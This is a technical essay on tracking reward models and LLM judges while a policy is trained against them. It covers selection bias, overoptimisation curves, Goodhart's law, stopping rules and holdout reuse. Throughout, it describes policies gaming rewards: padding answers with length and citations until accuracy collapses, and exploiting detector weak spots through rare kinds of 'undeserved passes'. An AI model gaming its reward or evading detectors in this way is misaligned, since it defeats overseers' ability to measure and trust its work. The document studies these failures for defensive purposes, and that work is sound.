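Suppose each of four updates makes the judge 0.06 more lenient. After each update, the company shows its raters the judge's scores as feedback, which makes them 0.03 more lenient. It then tunes the judge to the raters' new labels, which makes the judge 0.03 stricter. The gap between the judge and the raters returns to 0.02 every time. After the fourth update, both are 0.12 too lenient, and an answer that deserves 0.70 gets a human label of 0.82.

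In the diagnostic table, this looks as if the raters and the judge were both given a looser standard, although nobody revised the standard. The company can detect the problem only because it kept the original anchor labels unchanged. If it had replaced them after every update, all three measurements would have looked normal.

The team should therefore correct either the raters or the judge while keeping the other unchanged. If the raters have drifted, the team retrains them first, using labels from experts who haven't seen the judge's scores. It then has the retrained raters label a new sample and adjusts the judge to those labels. After each step, it repeats the three measurements to check whether the correction worked and whether it changed anything else.

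A deliberate revision of the standard is an exception, because the raters and the judge have to adopt it together, as they do at Netflix. Both should score the anchors just before and just after the revision. The change in each one's scores is the intended shift, which the team can subtract when it investigates the next alarm.

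## Tracking a reward model while a policy is trained against it

An LLM judge that monitors a product only scores the answers customers get, whereas a reward model's scores also change which answers the policy gives. The training algorithm compares answers and makes those similar to the highest-scoring ones more likely, whether the high scores come from good answers or from the reward model overrating them. Errors that would cancel out in a random sample therefore add up in the answers that training favours, even if the reward model, the raters and the questions all stay the same.

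### Selecting for score also selects for error

Suppose the true quality of answers to a prompt and the reward model's error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy reward is their sum. Averaged over randomly chosen answers, the error is zero.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose n is 16. The highest of 16 standard normal values is 1.77 on average, and the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the chosen answer's expected proxy reward is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and error have equal variance, so on average 1.25 of that is a true gain in quality and 1.25 is error.

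The average gap has grown from 0 to 1.25 although the reward model hasn't changed. The gap would be smaller with a more accurate reward model. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner's proxy reward would be 1.97 and the true gain 1.58.

Selecting harder can improve the answers even when the proxy reward overstates the gain. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the expected proxy reward is 4.58 and the true gain is 2.29. Half of the apparent improvement is still false, but the selected answers are better than with 16.

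This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose one answer in 1,000 also triggers a flaw in the reward model and receives an extra 10 points, regardless of its quality:

| Answers sampled | Chance that at least one triggers the flaw | Winner's proxy reward | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.62 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.61 |
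| 1,000 | 63% | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 10.8 | 0.63 |

The proxy reward keeps rising, while true quality peaks at a little over 100 answers and then falls. With many more answers, true quality would recover somewhat, because there would be several flawed answers to choose from and some would be good. If the error follows a power law, there is always a larger error to find, and the true gain eventually returns towards zero. A test on 200 random answers would probably miss the flaw in the table, since there is only an 18% chance that any of them would have it.

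### When a calibration curve survives training

In the first example, a proxy reward of s corresponds to an average quality of s/2, both before and after selection. A team that knew this relationship could correctly convert the proxy reward of 2.50 into an average quality of 1.25. Subtracting the average gap between reward and quality measured before selection would leave the incorrect estimate of 2.50 unchanged, because that gap was zero.

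The curve survives because best-of-n changes the probability of an answer only through its score. For a single prompt,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × w(score)

where, ignoring ties, w is proportional to the share of answers with lower scores, raised to the power n − 1. The ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective has the same form, with w = exp(score/β). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approximate that solution by reweighting a large pool of sampled answers.

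Suppose a reward model scores ten possible answers at 0.9, and people would give half of them 0.9 and half 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If optimisation makes all ten four times as likely relative to answers with other scores, their average human score is still 0.7. The average gap between the reward model's scores and people's scores can still grow, because more of the policy's answers now score 0.9. If the gap is 0.2 at a score of 0.9 and zero elsewhere, and the share of answers scoring 0.9 rises from 20% to 50%, the average gap rises from 0.04 to 0.10. During training, a team should therefore expect the average gap to change, and should check whether the average human score at each reward model score changes too.

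In practice the curve often fails, partly because training pushes the policy's scores into a range where the team has few labels. In the normal example, only about eight of 200 random answers score above 2.50, and there is an 11% chance that at least one of them scores above 4.58. The top of the fitted curve is therefore mostly guesswork.

Training also changes which prompts the high scores come from. Suppose the reward model gives 0.9 to some answers about billing and some about installation, but the correct value is 0.9 for the billing answers and 0.6 for the installation answers. At first, 80% of the answers at that score are about billing, so the pooled curve maps 0.9 to 0.84. Then the policy learns to get 0.9 on installation questions more often. Once each topic supplies half of these answers, the correct pooled value is 0.75, even though neither topic's own curve has changed.

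Finally, real training updates parameters that all prompts share, using a small sample of answers, rather than reweighting a fixed list of answers. It therefore spreads habits that transfer easily between prompts, such as a confident opening, more than a correct fix for one installation error. As a result, two answers with the same score can gain probability at very different rates, and the average quality at that score can fall. The goblin references in OpenAI's models are an extreme case, because they spread to outputs that never received the Nerdy reward.

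### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how proxy reward and true quality diverge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of truth. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

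They plotted the results against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root comes naturally from the normal example. The ideal KL-penalised solution there raises average quality by 1/β at a KL of 1/β², so the gain equals √KL. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

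Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The first curve, for best-of-n, peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25 nats (the unit when KL uses natural logarithms). Best-of-n has a KL of about log n − (n − 1)/n, so this corresponds to choosing among roughly 1,400 answers. The gain is 1.25 at the peak and falls back to zero by d = 5. The second curve, for reinforcement learning, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is a KL of about 20 for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4. Its formula can't hold near d = 0, where the slope is infinite.

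These curves established the pattern, but a team can't use them to find its own stopping point. To fit α and β, it would first have to measure true quality over much of a run, which is the expensive part. The setup also excluded some of the errors that matter most. If the gold model had learned to overrate long answers, long answers counted as good, and optimising for length looked like progress. The gold model also gave consistent labels, unlike real raters, who disagree and change.

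The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same decline in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes within the first pass through the data. It also reports that reward models that reason before scoring did better than others on validation data, but that this advantage shrank and often reversed when a policy was trained against them. A reward model with good offline accuracy therefore still needs monitoring. Quality keeps rising when errors are light-tailed, as in the first example, so the survey goes too far in calling the eventual decline a structural guarantee.

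### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model, the true gain from any policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit reflects the cost of selection, since picking the best of n answers takes a KL of roughly log n. The second comes from the data. M comparisons mention at most 2M different answers, so they can't help a policy choose among any others, and the best of 2pM normal values lies about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above average.

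The second limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, the most favourable case, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would justify another 2.3 nats, and doubling a budget would require roughly squaring the amount of data. This reasoning does not justify a fixed KL limit copied from another project.

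The formula levels off but never declines, because the proxy in the proof equals the expected quality of each answer given the comparisons. Such a proxy is calibrated by definition, so the average proxy reward of the selected answers matches their average true reward however hard the policy optimises. A decline has to come from a reward model whose scores differ from that expected quality.

The test of the law used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data M, it measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results rule out growth as fast as √M or M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M for this proxy. The advantage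 of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels, although log M then fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

The revision keeps the original's main weakness, which is using a reward model in place of people. It also drops policy training. Best-of-n and reweighting both choose among answers from a fixed model, so the experiment can't include behaviours that spread through shared parameters. The law is useful for planning how much optimisation a dataset might support, but it can't replace labels from the training run.

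### A run where the proxy rose and accuracy collapsed

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately bad reward. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, each standardised and capped, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Correctness did not count towards the reward, but they logged it for every answer.

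The smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers. The true reward (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer) stayed close to zero. Accuracy on 320 separate test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

The average true reward stayed nearly flat despite the collapse because the model stopped answering most questions. Before training, it answered 90.0% of the test questions (50.0% correct, 40.0% wrong), for an average true reward of +0.10. Afterwards it answered 10.9% (7.2% correct, 3.7% wrong), for an average of about +0.035. Because the average alone barely shows this change, a team should plot the share of missing or unreadable answers separately.

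The model had to put its final answer on the last line of a response limited to 256 tokens. The proxy kept rewarding longer responses up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows. Responses grew until they hit the limit, and many were probably cut off before the final answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't distinguish this from a learned reluctance to commit to an answer. They could test it by giving the trained model a higher limit.

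By step 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions had already fallen from 50.0% to 33.3%, while the proxy reward had risen only from −0.35 to −0.09 since step 15. That drop in accuracy is about twice its standard error, so it would have justified a closer look but not a firm conclusion. A team that collected its first labels halfway through the run would have found the problem far too late.

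One of their own diagnostic scores, a measure of how "lawyerly" an answer looked, also failed. It depended almost entirely on length and ended near its maximum of 1. A monitor that depends on the same feature as the reward will rise with the reward.

This result comes from a single run with a hand-written reward and an unusually tight length limit. It shows that such a failure is possible but is only weak evidence of how often learned reward models fail this badly.

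### A run where the reward stayed close to the truth

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports the opposite outcome. Its reward model, built on a 27-billion-parameter language model, estimates the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, without seeing the reference solution. The researchers ask the question with the two options in both orders, average the results, and apply a Platt correction, which they fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and then froze.

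They trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps and measured calibration on all 25,600 of its answers. They compared the reward with a judge that had the same base model, prompt and correction procedure, but used ordinary next-token probabilities:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on 500 test problems | ECE on the policy's own answers | Average reward minus true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
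| None (before training) | 72.2% | – | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – | – |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | −0.13 to −0.09 |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% | 0.074 | −0.06 to −0.04 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – | – |

The calibrated reward trained the policy about as well as the answer key did. The random reward, a control needed because some models improve under almost any reinforcement learning, brought no significant gain. The calibrated reward beat the ordinary judge by 1.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +3.1, so the difference could be noise. Better calibration on the policy's answers didn't clearly produce a better policy. One reason is that the algorithm learns from differences among eight answers to the same problem, and in 57% of these groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong.

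Calibration broke down in a second run, on 1,758 problems that the untrained policy mostly failed. The average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The reward model accepted 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout, so the policy doesn't seem to have found a way to exploit it. The main cause was probably the selection of problems. The researchers had fitted the correction to a mixture of easy and hard problems, and it didn't transfer to a set where most answers were wrong. They suggest refitting it on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but had not tried this.

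The study provides the best available measurement of a reward model's calibration during training, but its conditions favoured the reward model. FuturixAI tested its own model, in one subject and with one random seed, and the reward model was about 15 times as large as the policy. Training lasted a hundred steps, which may be too few for a small policy to find rare flaws in the reward model.

### Calibration inside a feedback loop

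An agent can also adapt to an evaluator without updating its own parameters. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (Liu, 2026) studied an agent that keeps a weight for each of 11 strategies, such as working step by step. In every round, the agent draws a strategy, and the evaluator compares its answer with one from a fixed baseline strategy. In the standard version, a win multiplies the strategy's weight by 1.08 and a loss multiplies it by 0.96. A strategy therefore gains weight if it wins more than about a third of its comparisons, and even a weak bias in the evaluator can build up.

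In the calibrated version, the evaluator outputs the probability c that the strategy's answer is better, and the weight changes by 0.08 × (2c − 1), so a probability of 0.5 leaves it unchanged. About 31% of the evaluator's judgements were between 0.4 and 0.6. The standard version would have counted each of these as a full win or loss.

Liu measured "coupling", or how far the final weights on one kind of task still depended on earlier adaptation to another kind. Averaged over five seeds, calibration reduced coupling by 20% in one direction, from 0.924 to 0.744, and by 49% in the other, from 1.580 to 0.806. But a control that made wins and losses count equally, without calibration, lowered coupling in the second direction to 1.024, which is more than 70% of the reduction seen with calibration.

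The remaining effect is hard to interpret. As written, the calibrated rule adds to the weights instead of multiplying them, so the two versions differ in more than calibration. The correction used the evaluator's own verdicts, ten at a time, and Liu mentions no human labels. The paper is also inconsistent about which models Liu used, and gives the reduction as 23% to 31% in some places and 20% to 49% in others. It supports the modest recommendation of letting uncertain judgements cause small updates. Liu didn't measure whether the agent ends up with better strategies.

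### What to record during training

Most teams have no answer key, so they must combine several weaker signals. Comparing these signals across checkpoints requires fixed prompts, fixed sampling settings and a frozen reward model. If the team retrains the reward model during the run, it has to start a new series of measurements.

Here is how the software company's run might look, with invented figures. The LLM judge plays no part in training, and "top tenth" means the 10% of answers with the highest rewards:

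| KL in nats | Average reward | LLM judge | Human average | Human average, top tenth | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 120 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 135 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 180 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 260 |

The judge's score keeps rising because the judge overrates the same long, confident answers as the reward model. The human average is flat between 2 and 5 nats, which might be noise. The clearest early sign is the fall from 0.80 to 0.71 in the top tenth, the answers that further training will make more common. By 9 nats, people rate these answers below the rest.

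A second evaluator is most useful if it differs from the reward model in its base model, its training data and, if possible, its method. It should also have no part in training or in choosing checkpoints. If the reward rises while the second evaluator's score falls, the team should collect labels at once. If both rise, they may still share a bias. Tests of unrelated skills are also useful. In *Rufus-Air*, training on one set of prompts raised the reward slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Another set noticeably harmed coding. The developers changed the prompts, and in the released run the other benchmarks they monitored moved by at most 1.3 points.

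The team should plot reward against KL as well as against training steps, since two runs can move very different distances from the starting policy in the same number of steps. A sharp rise in reward for little additional KL may mean that the policy has learned an easy way to raise its score without improving its answers. The team should also check whether KL is logged per token or per answer. Sahoo and Shenk report a KL of only 0.007 when accuracy had fallen by 17 points. If that is an average per token, as some training software logs it, it comes to about 1 nat for an answer of 140 tokens. Harmless changes, such as a new greeting, also raise KL, so no particular value proves that quality has dropped.

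Answer length is easy to track but hard to interpret. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the average length grew from 837 tokens to 1,056, but it also grew to 1,049 when the answer key was the reward, so the policy was probably just reasoning for longer. In the legal run, a similar trend pushed the final answer past the length limit. Recording how many answers hit the limit, as *Rufus-Air* does in all its runs, helps to tell these cases apart. *Rufus-Air* also subtracts a penalty for excessive length, but only from positive rewards. Since the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, long answers on a topic where rewards are negative would not be penalized.

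Disagreement among several reward models can reveal answers unlike those in their training data. The models have different zero points, so the team should compare how far each one scores the new answer above or below a fixed reference answer. If three models score the new answer 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 points above the reference, they agree. Differences of 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5 have the same average, but at least one model must be wrong. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that optimising against such an ensemble substantially reduces overoptimisation. However, models trained on the same comparisons can share mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right.

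InfoRM, a reward model developed by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, provides a different warning. It compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, and its training rewards keeping information that predicts human preferences and discarding the rest. Miao and colleagues compute these numbers for answers from the starting model and find their average μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a new answer with numbers h, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance

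D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

which measures how unusual the answer is, taking into account that some of the numbers vary together. If the starting answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value. They flag answers with p below 0.01 and track the flagged share.

If the policy hasn't changed, about 20 of 2,000 answers should be flagged by chance, and a count above 33 would be outside three-sigma limits. Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers stood out in this way across four language models and 15 datasets, and proposed using the flagged share to decide when to stop training early. But GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, so the method can miss the kinds of hacking that GPT-4 misses. An answer can also be flagged because it is better than anything the starting model wrote. And if the numbers aren't normally distributed,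 the usual share won't be 1%, so the team should first measure it on a separate batch of answers from the starting model.

### Choosing which answers to label

Labeling a random sample of answers is the simplest way to estimate average quality, but it usually misses flaws as rare as the one-in-1,000 example above. Sorting the answers by reward would put the affected ones at the top.

A good compromise is to label some of each under known weights. Suppose the company divides 2,000 answers into the 200 with the highest rewards and the other 1,800, and labels a random 100 from each group. As with Netflix's weekly sample, each group then counts in proportion to its share of all the answers. At the last checkpoint in the company's table, people give the top group 0.62 and the others 0.71, so the estimate is

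0.1 × 0.62 + 0.9 × 0.71 ≈ 0.70

If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.023, compared with 0.018 for 200 random labels, but the standard error for the top tenth falls from 0.056 to 0.025. A new calibration curve fitted with the same weights also has more labels at the scores the policy is moving towards.

The team can also use best-of-n sampling to predict whether further training on the same reward will help. It generates four answers to each prompt, selects the one the reward model scores highest, and asks raters to compare it with a random one of the other three. If raters no longer prefer the highest-scoring answer, further training is unlikely to help. About 200 comparisons are enough to detect a 60% preference with 80% power.

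### A stopping rule

The team needs to decide in advance which result will end the run, because a rising reward curve makes it tempting to continue. The rule below relies on human comparisons, and the cheaper signals are used only to decide when to collect labels early.

At each scheduled checkpoint, raters compare the new answers with those of the last accepted checkpoint on 200 prompts, without knowing which is which. If the new checkpoint wins more than 55.8% of the comparisons, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, the team accepts it and continues. If it wins less than 44.2%, the team stops and returns to the last accepted checkpoint. If the result falls in between, the team trains for one more interval, then stops if the next checkpoint still doesn't beat the last accepted one.

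These are the error rates, assuming that each interval changes quality by the same amount:

| True win rate of each checkpoint over the one before | Accepted at the first comparison | Run stopped by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (improving) | 41% | 7% |
| 50% (no change) | 5% | 90% |
| 45% (getting worse) | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The second comparison is much more reliable than the first because it covers two intervals of change. If each checkpoint beats the one before it 55% of the time, it beats the one two steps back about 60% of the time. If each checkpoint were compared only with its immediate predecessor, a slow decline could go unnoticed for a long time.

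The 7% risk of stopping a good run adds up. Over ten intervals of steady improvement, the rule would end the run too early about 36% of the time. Doubling the sample to 400 comparisons and narrowing the thresholds to 54.1% and 45.9% cuts this ten-interval risk to about 2%. A team that can't afford so many labels can space its checkpoints further apart, but it would then notice a decline later.

More labels don't help if the raters share the reward model's biases, so the company should also stop training if accuracy falls on a set of questions with known answers. The overall win rate can hide poor results on a small group of questions. A checkpoint that wins 60% of the time on most questions but 20% on the 5% that concern data loss still wins 58% overall, and so passes the rule. Topics like data loss need separate labels and limits.

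Choosing the checkpoint with the highest average rating makes its measured quality too high, just as best-of-16 selection does. If eight checkpoints are equally good and the company measures each with 200 ratings, the highest average will be about 0.025 too high. The team should collect new labels for only the chosen checkpoint before reporting the final model's quality.

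## Keeping checks independent of the training signal

A check is independent of training if its results have never influenced the policy. Results influence the policy when they enter the reward, or when the team uses them to choose a checkpoint or change the training recipe. A good result on the check is then weaker evidence of good answers, because the team has already favoured policies that do well on it.

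### Accuracy where the evaluator is weakest

As training favours answers that the evaluator overrates, the evaluator's mistakes concentrate where it is weakest. According to Wang and colleagues, this tends to be among answers that its training data barely covered. Its past accuracy was measured on a different mix of answers from the one it now scores.

Suppose the software company trains its assistant on hard technical questions with an automatic check. A correct answer earns 3 and a wrong one 0. An honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time, so it earns 1.05 on average. Some answers pass the check without solving the problem. Such an undeserved pass also earns 3, unless a separate detector catches it, in which case it earns 0:

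| Kind of answer | Detection rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | – | 1.05 |
| Undeserved pass, common kind | 90% | 0.30 |
| Undeserved pass, rare kind | 60% | 1.20 |

If the rare kind makes up 5% of undeserved passes before training, the detector catches 88.5% of all undeserved passes. But the rare kind earns more reward than honest work, so training makes it more common, and the overall detection rate falls towards 60% even though the detector hasn't changed.

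Cheating stops raising the expected reward when 3 × (1 − detection rate) is below 1.05, which requires a detection rate above 65%. A detector that catches 70% of every kind of cheating would be safer here than the one that catches 88.5% on average. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found in training experiments that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance during training, and that patterned errors did more harm than random ones.

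The 65% threshold depends on how hard the questions are. If honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, they earn 0.60 on average and the detector has to catch 80% of undeserved passes, but it only has to catch 40% if honest attempts succeed 60% of the time. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts lowers their average reward to 0.945, which raises the threshold from 65% to 68.5%.

A random sample gives a poor estimate of the worst detection rate. Among 200 undeserved passes, only about ten would be of the rare kind, which leaves a margin of error of 30 percentage points. If the true detection rate for some kind of answer is 80%, the company needs about 72 examples of that kind for an 80% chance of showing that the rate exceeds 65%. Picking the lowest of many estimates also tends to understate the true rate. If the detector catches 90% of each of 20 kinds, and the company tests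 72 examples of each, the lowest estimate will be about 83%. The company should therefore use some of its examples to find the kinds the detector misses most and others to measure the detection rates for those kinds.

It also needs to look for weak spots that nobody has thought of. Companies often give this job to a red team, a group that deliberately searches for failures. But *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, warns that red teams usually have less computing power, less data and less freedom to train models than frontier model developers. The lowest detection rate a red team finds is therefore probably higher than the lowest that training would find.

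### The four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. Each undermines a different part of the monitoring described so far.

Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy value, as in best-of-16 sampling, also selects for a high error. The effect undermines any correction that subtracts an average gap measured before selection. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is also the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule, which here amounts to using a calibration curve.

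In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves scores into a range where the calibration curve no longer holds, either because the fitted curve was too simple or because the relationship between the judge's scores and human ratings is different there. Suppose people rate answers 0.02 below the judge's score when that score is at most 0.85, and 0.25 below it when the score is higher. A line fitted to answers scored below 0.85 predicts a human rating of 0.93 for an answer the judge scores 0.95, but people would give it 0.70. More data from below 0.85 would not reveal this error. *Embedded Agency* notes that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than regressional error.

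Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal usually rise together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces long answers that are no better. The correlation between length and quality also undermines the regression on several features. If length and human-rated quality have a correlation of 0.9 in the labelled answers, the standard error of the length effect is 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated, so the regression can easily miss a real bias. Comparing matched answers that differ only in length avoids this problem because the team sets the length itself.

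Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with its own goals, and raters are the simplest case. If the company pays a bonus for consistency on blind repeats, a rater can earn it by always choosing the longer answer. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In their model, the agent raises the measure through some factor that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the measure.

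Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern without any intent by the policy. This undermines a fixed list of bias tests, because the list is unlikely to include a feature that hardly varied in the old answers, such as goblins. Gao and colleagues left adversarial effects out of their 2022 study because they considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their curves might not hold for more capable models.

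### How selection wears out a test

A test can lose its value even if its scores never enter the reward. Suppose the company has 20 equally good checkpoints and measures each with a standard error of 0.02. If it picks the checkpoint with the highest score, that score will overstate the checkpoint's quality by about 0.037 on average.

If the release rule requires an improvement of 0.03 over a precisely measured old product, a single checkpoint that is no better has a 7% chance of passing. The best of 20 such checkpoints has a 75% chance. Retesting the winner on new answers and new labels brings the chance back to 7%.

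Choosing among five checkpoints on the same test set already inflates the winner's score by 0.023, nearly half the 0.050 inflation from choosing among 100. A team that waits until it has made a hundred comparisons to replace its test set is therefore replacing it too late.

Developers can make a test even less reliable by combining results from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features and random yes-or-no labels, so no method could predict the labels better than 50% of the time. In the simulation, an analyst split the data into a training half and a held-out half, kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both, and combined up to 500 of them into a predictor by voting. The predictor appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out half but was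 right only half the time on new data.

About 500 of the 10,000 features pass the screen by chance, with an average held-out correlation of roughly 0.015. Summing them shifts the total vote towards the correct label by 0.015 × √500 ≈ 0.34 standard deviations, for an apparent accuracy of about 63%. A company that tries thousands of small changes to a judge's prompt, keeps those that help on the anchors, and combines them could fool itself in the same way.

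### Reusable holdouts

Dwork and colleagues developed a program called Thresholdout that lets people reuse a held-out set more safely. Suppose the company is tuning its judge's prompt on one set of human labels and keeps another set hidden. Each time it asks for the judge's average gap, the program takes these steps:

1. Calculate the gap on both the tuning labels and the hidden labels.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, return the tuning figure.
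3. Otherwise, return the hidden figure plus noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The company learns very little about the hidden labels as long as its improvements are real. In the simulation, Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04 prevented the false 63% accuracy. In a second simulation, where 20 of the features predicted the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

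The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the guarantee requires far more data than a team is likely to have. To answer 100 questions to within 0.05, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten overfitted questions, the proof requires about 55 million hidden labels. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and say the proof's values aren't meant to be applied directly.

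A simpler option is to return only yes or no, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes for scientific hypotheses. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a related principle to competition leaderboards, updating a team's best score only when a new submission clearly beats it. This method performed well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested how much developers lose when they see only one bit of feedback after each attempt. AI research agents trained models for eight tasks, including a reward model with 5,000 validation comparisons. After each attempt, an agent saw either a numerical score or only whether it had beaten its previous best. In all eight tasks, agents with one-bit feedback did as well as those with numerical scores, or slightly better, on separate held-out data.

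One-bit feedback also gives a simple guarantee, because few different sequences of answers are possible. For a measure between 0 and 1, the error at the jth improvement is at most

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of test examples, N is the number of ways to place the first j improvements among the allowed attempts, and δ is the accepted chance of failure at that improvement. With 5,000 examples, 50 attempts, up to seven improvements and 95% confidence overall, the margin grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. The company's 400 anchors would give margins of 8 and 17 points. It can copy the design, but it can't use the guarantee to justify a decision that depends on a difference of 0.03.

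In practice, reusing a test set usually does less harm than these worst cases suggest. A review of over 100 Kaggle competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting, and when researchers built new test sets for well-known image benchmarks, accuracy changed but relative progress mostly held up. However, Allouah and Duchi (2026) argue in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that these results may not apply to tests with many criteria, where many more submissions can be the best on some criterion.

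For any fixed number of criteria, the necessary test size provably grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When the number of criteria grows in proportion to that logarithm, the test size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Their simulated developer submitted thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined the rules that the feedback favoured. When the feedback revealed only new records in the overall score, the final rule came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials on average. This rate was 95% when the feedback also revealed task scores for any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. On one benchmark,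 the rate rose from 1% to 99%. The attacks were designed to overfit and used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

Developers still need detailed scores to know what to fix. The company can get these from one set of answers, which it expects to become less reliable with use, and keep a separate set only for deciding whether the result is good enough.

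### Separating evaluators by use

A team can organise its checks by what their results are allowed to influence:

| Check | What the results may influence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with any detectors in the reward | Every training update | Its scores become weak evidence of quality |
| Selection judge and human comparisons | Which checkpoint the team keeps | Another evaluator to calibrate, and an inflated score for the winner |
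| Final audit with new human labels | Whether the product ships | New labels for every attempt, and little detail for developers |
| Measurements that never enter the reward | Investigations | The team gives up a usable training signal |

Separate evaluators help only if their mistakes differ. Suppose a detector in the reward and a separate judge each miss 10% of faulty answers. After training, the detector misses most of the faulty answers that remain. The judge will still catch 90% of those misses if the two make mistakes independently, but only 50% if it shares half of them. The company can estimate this overlap before training by collecting 500 faulty answers and testing the judge on the 50 or so that the detector misses. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle on shared blind spots, which is a reason to keep the selection judge fixed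 during a run.

Anchors and audit questions stay useful longer if the training team can't see them, so someone outside that team should hold them and report only the result. But secrecy also prevents outside reviewers from finding bad questions. Publishing each batch after it is retired lets reviewers check it, though late, and each replacement batch needs new labels.

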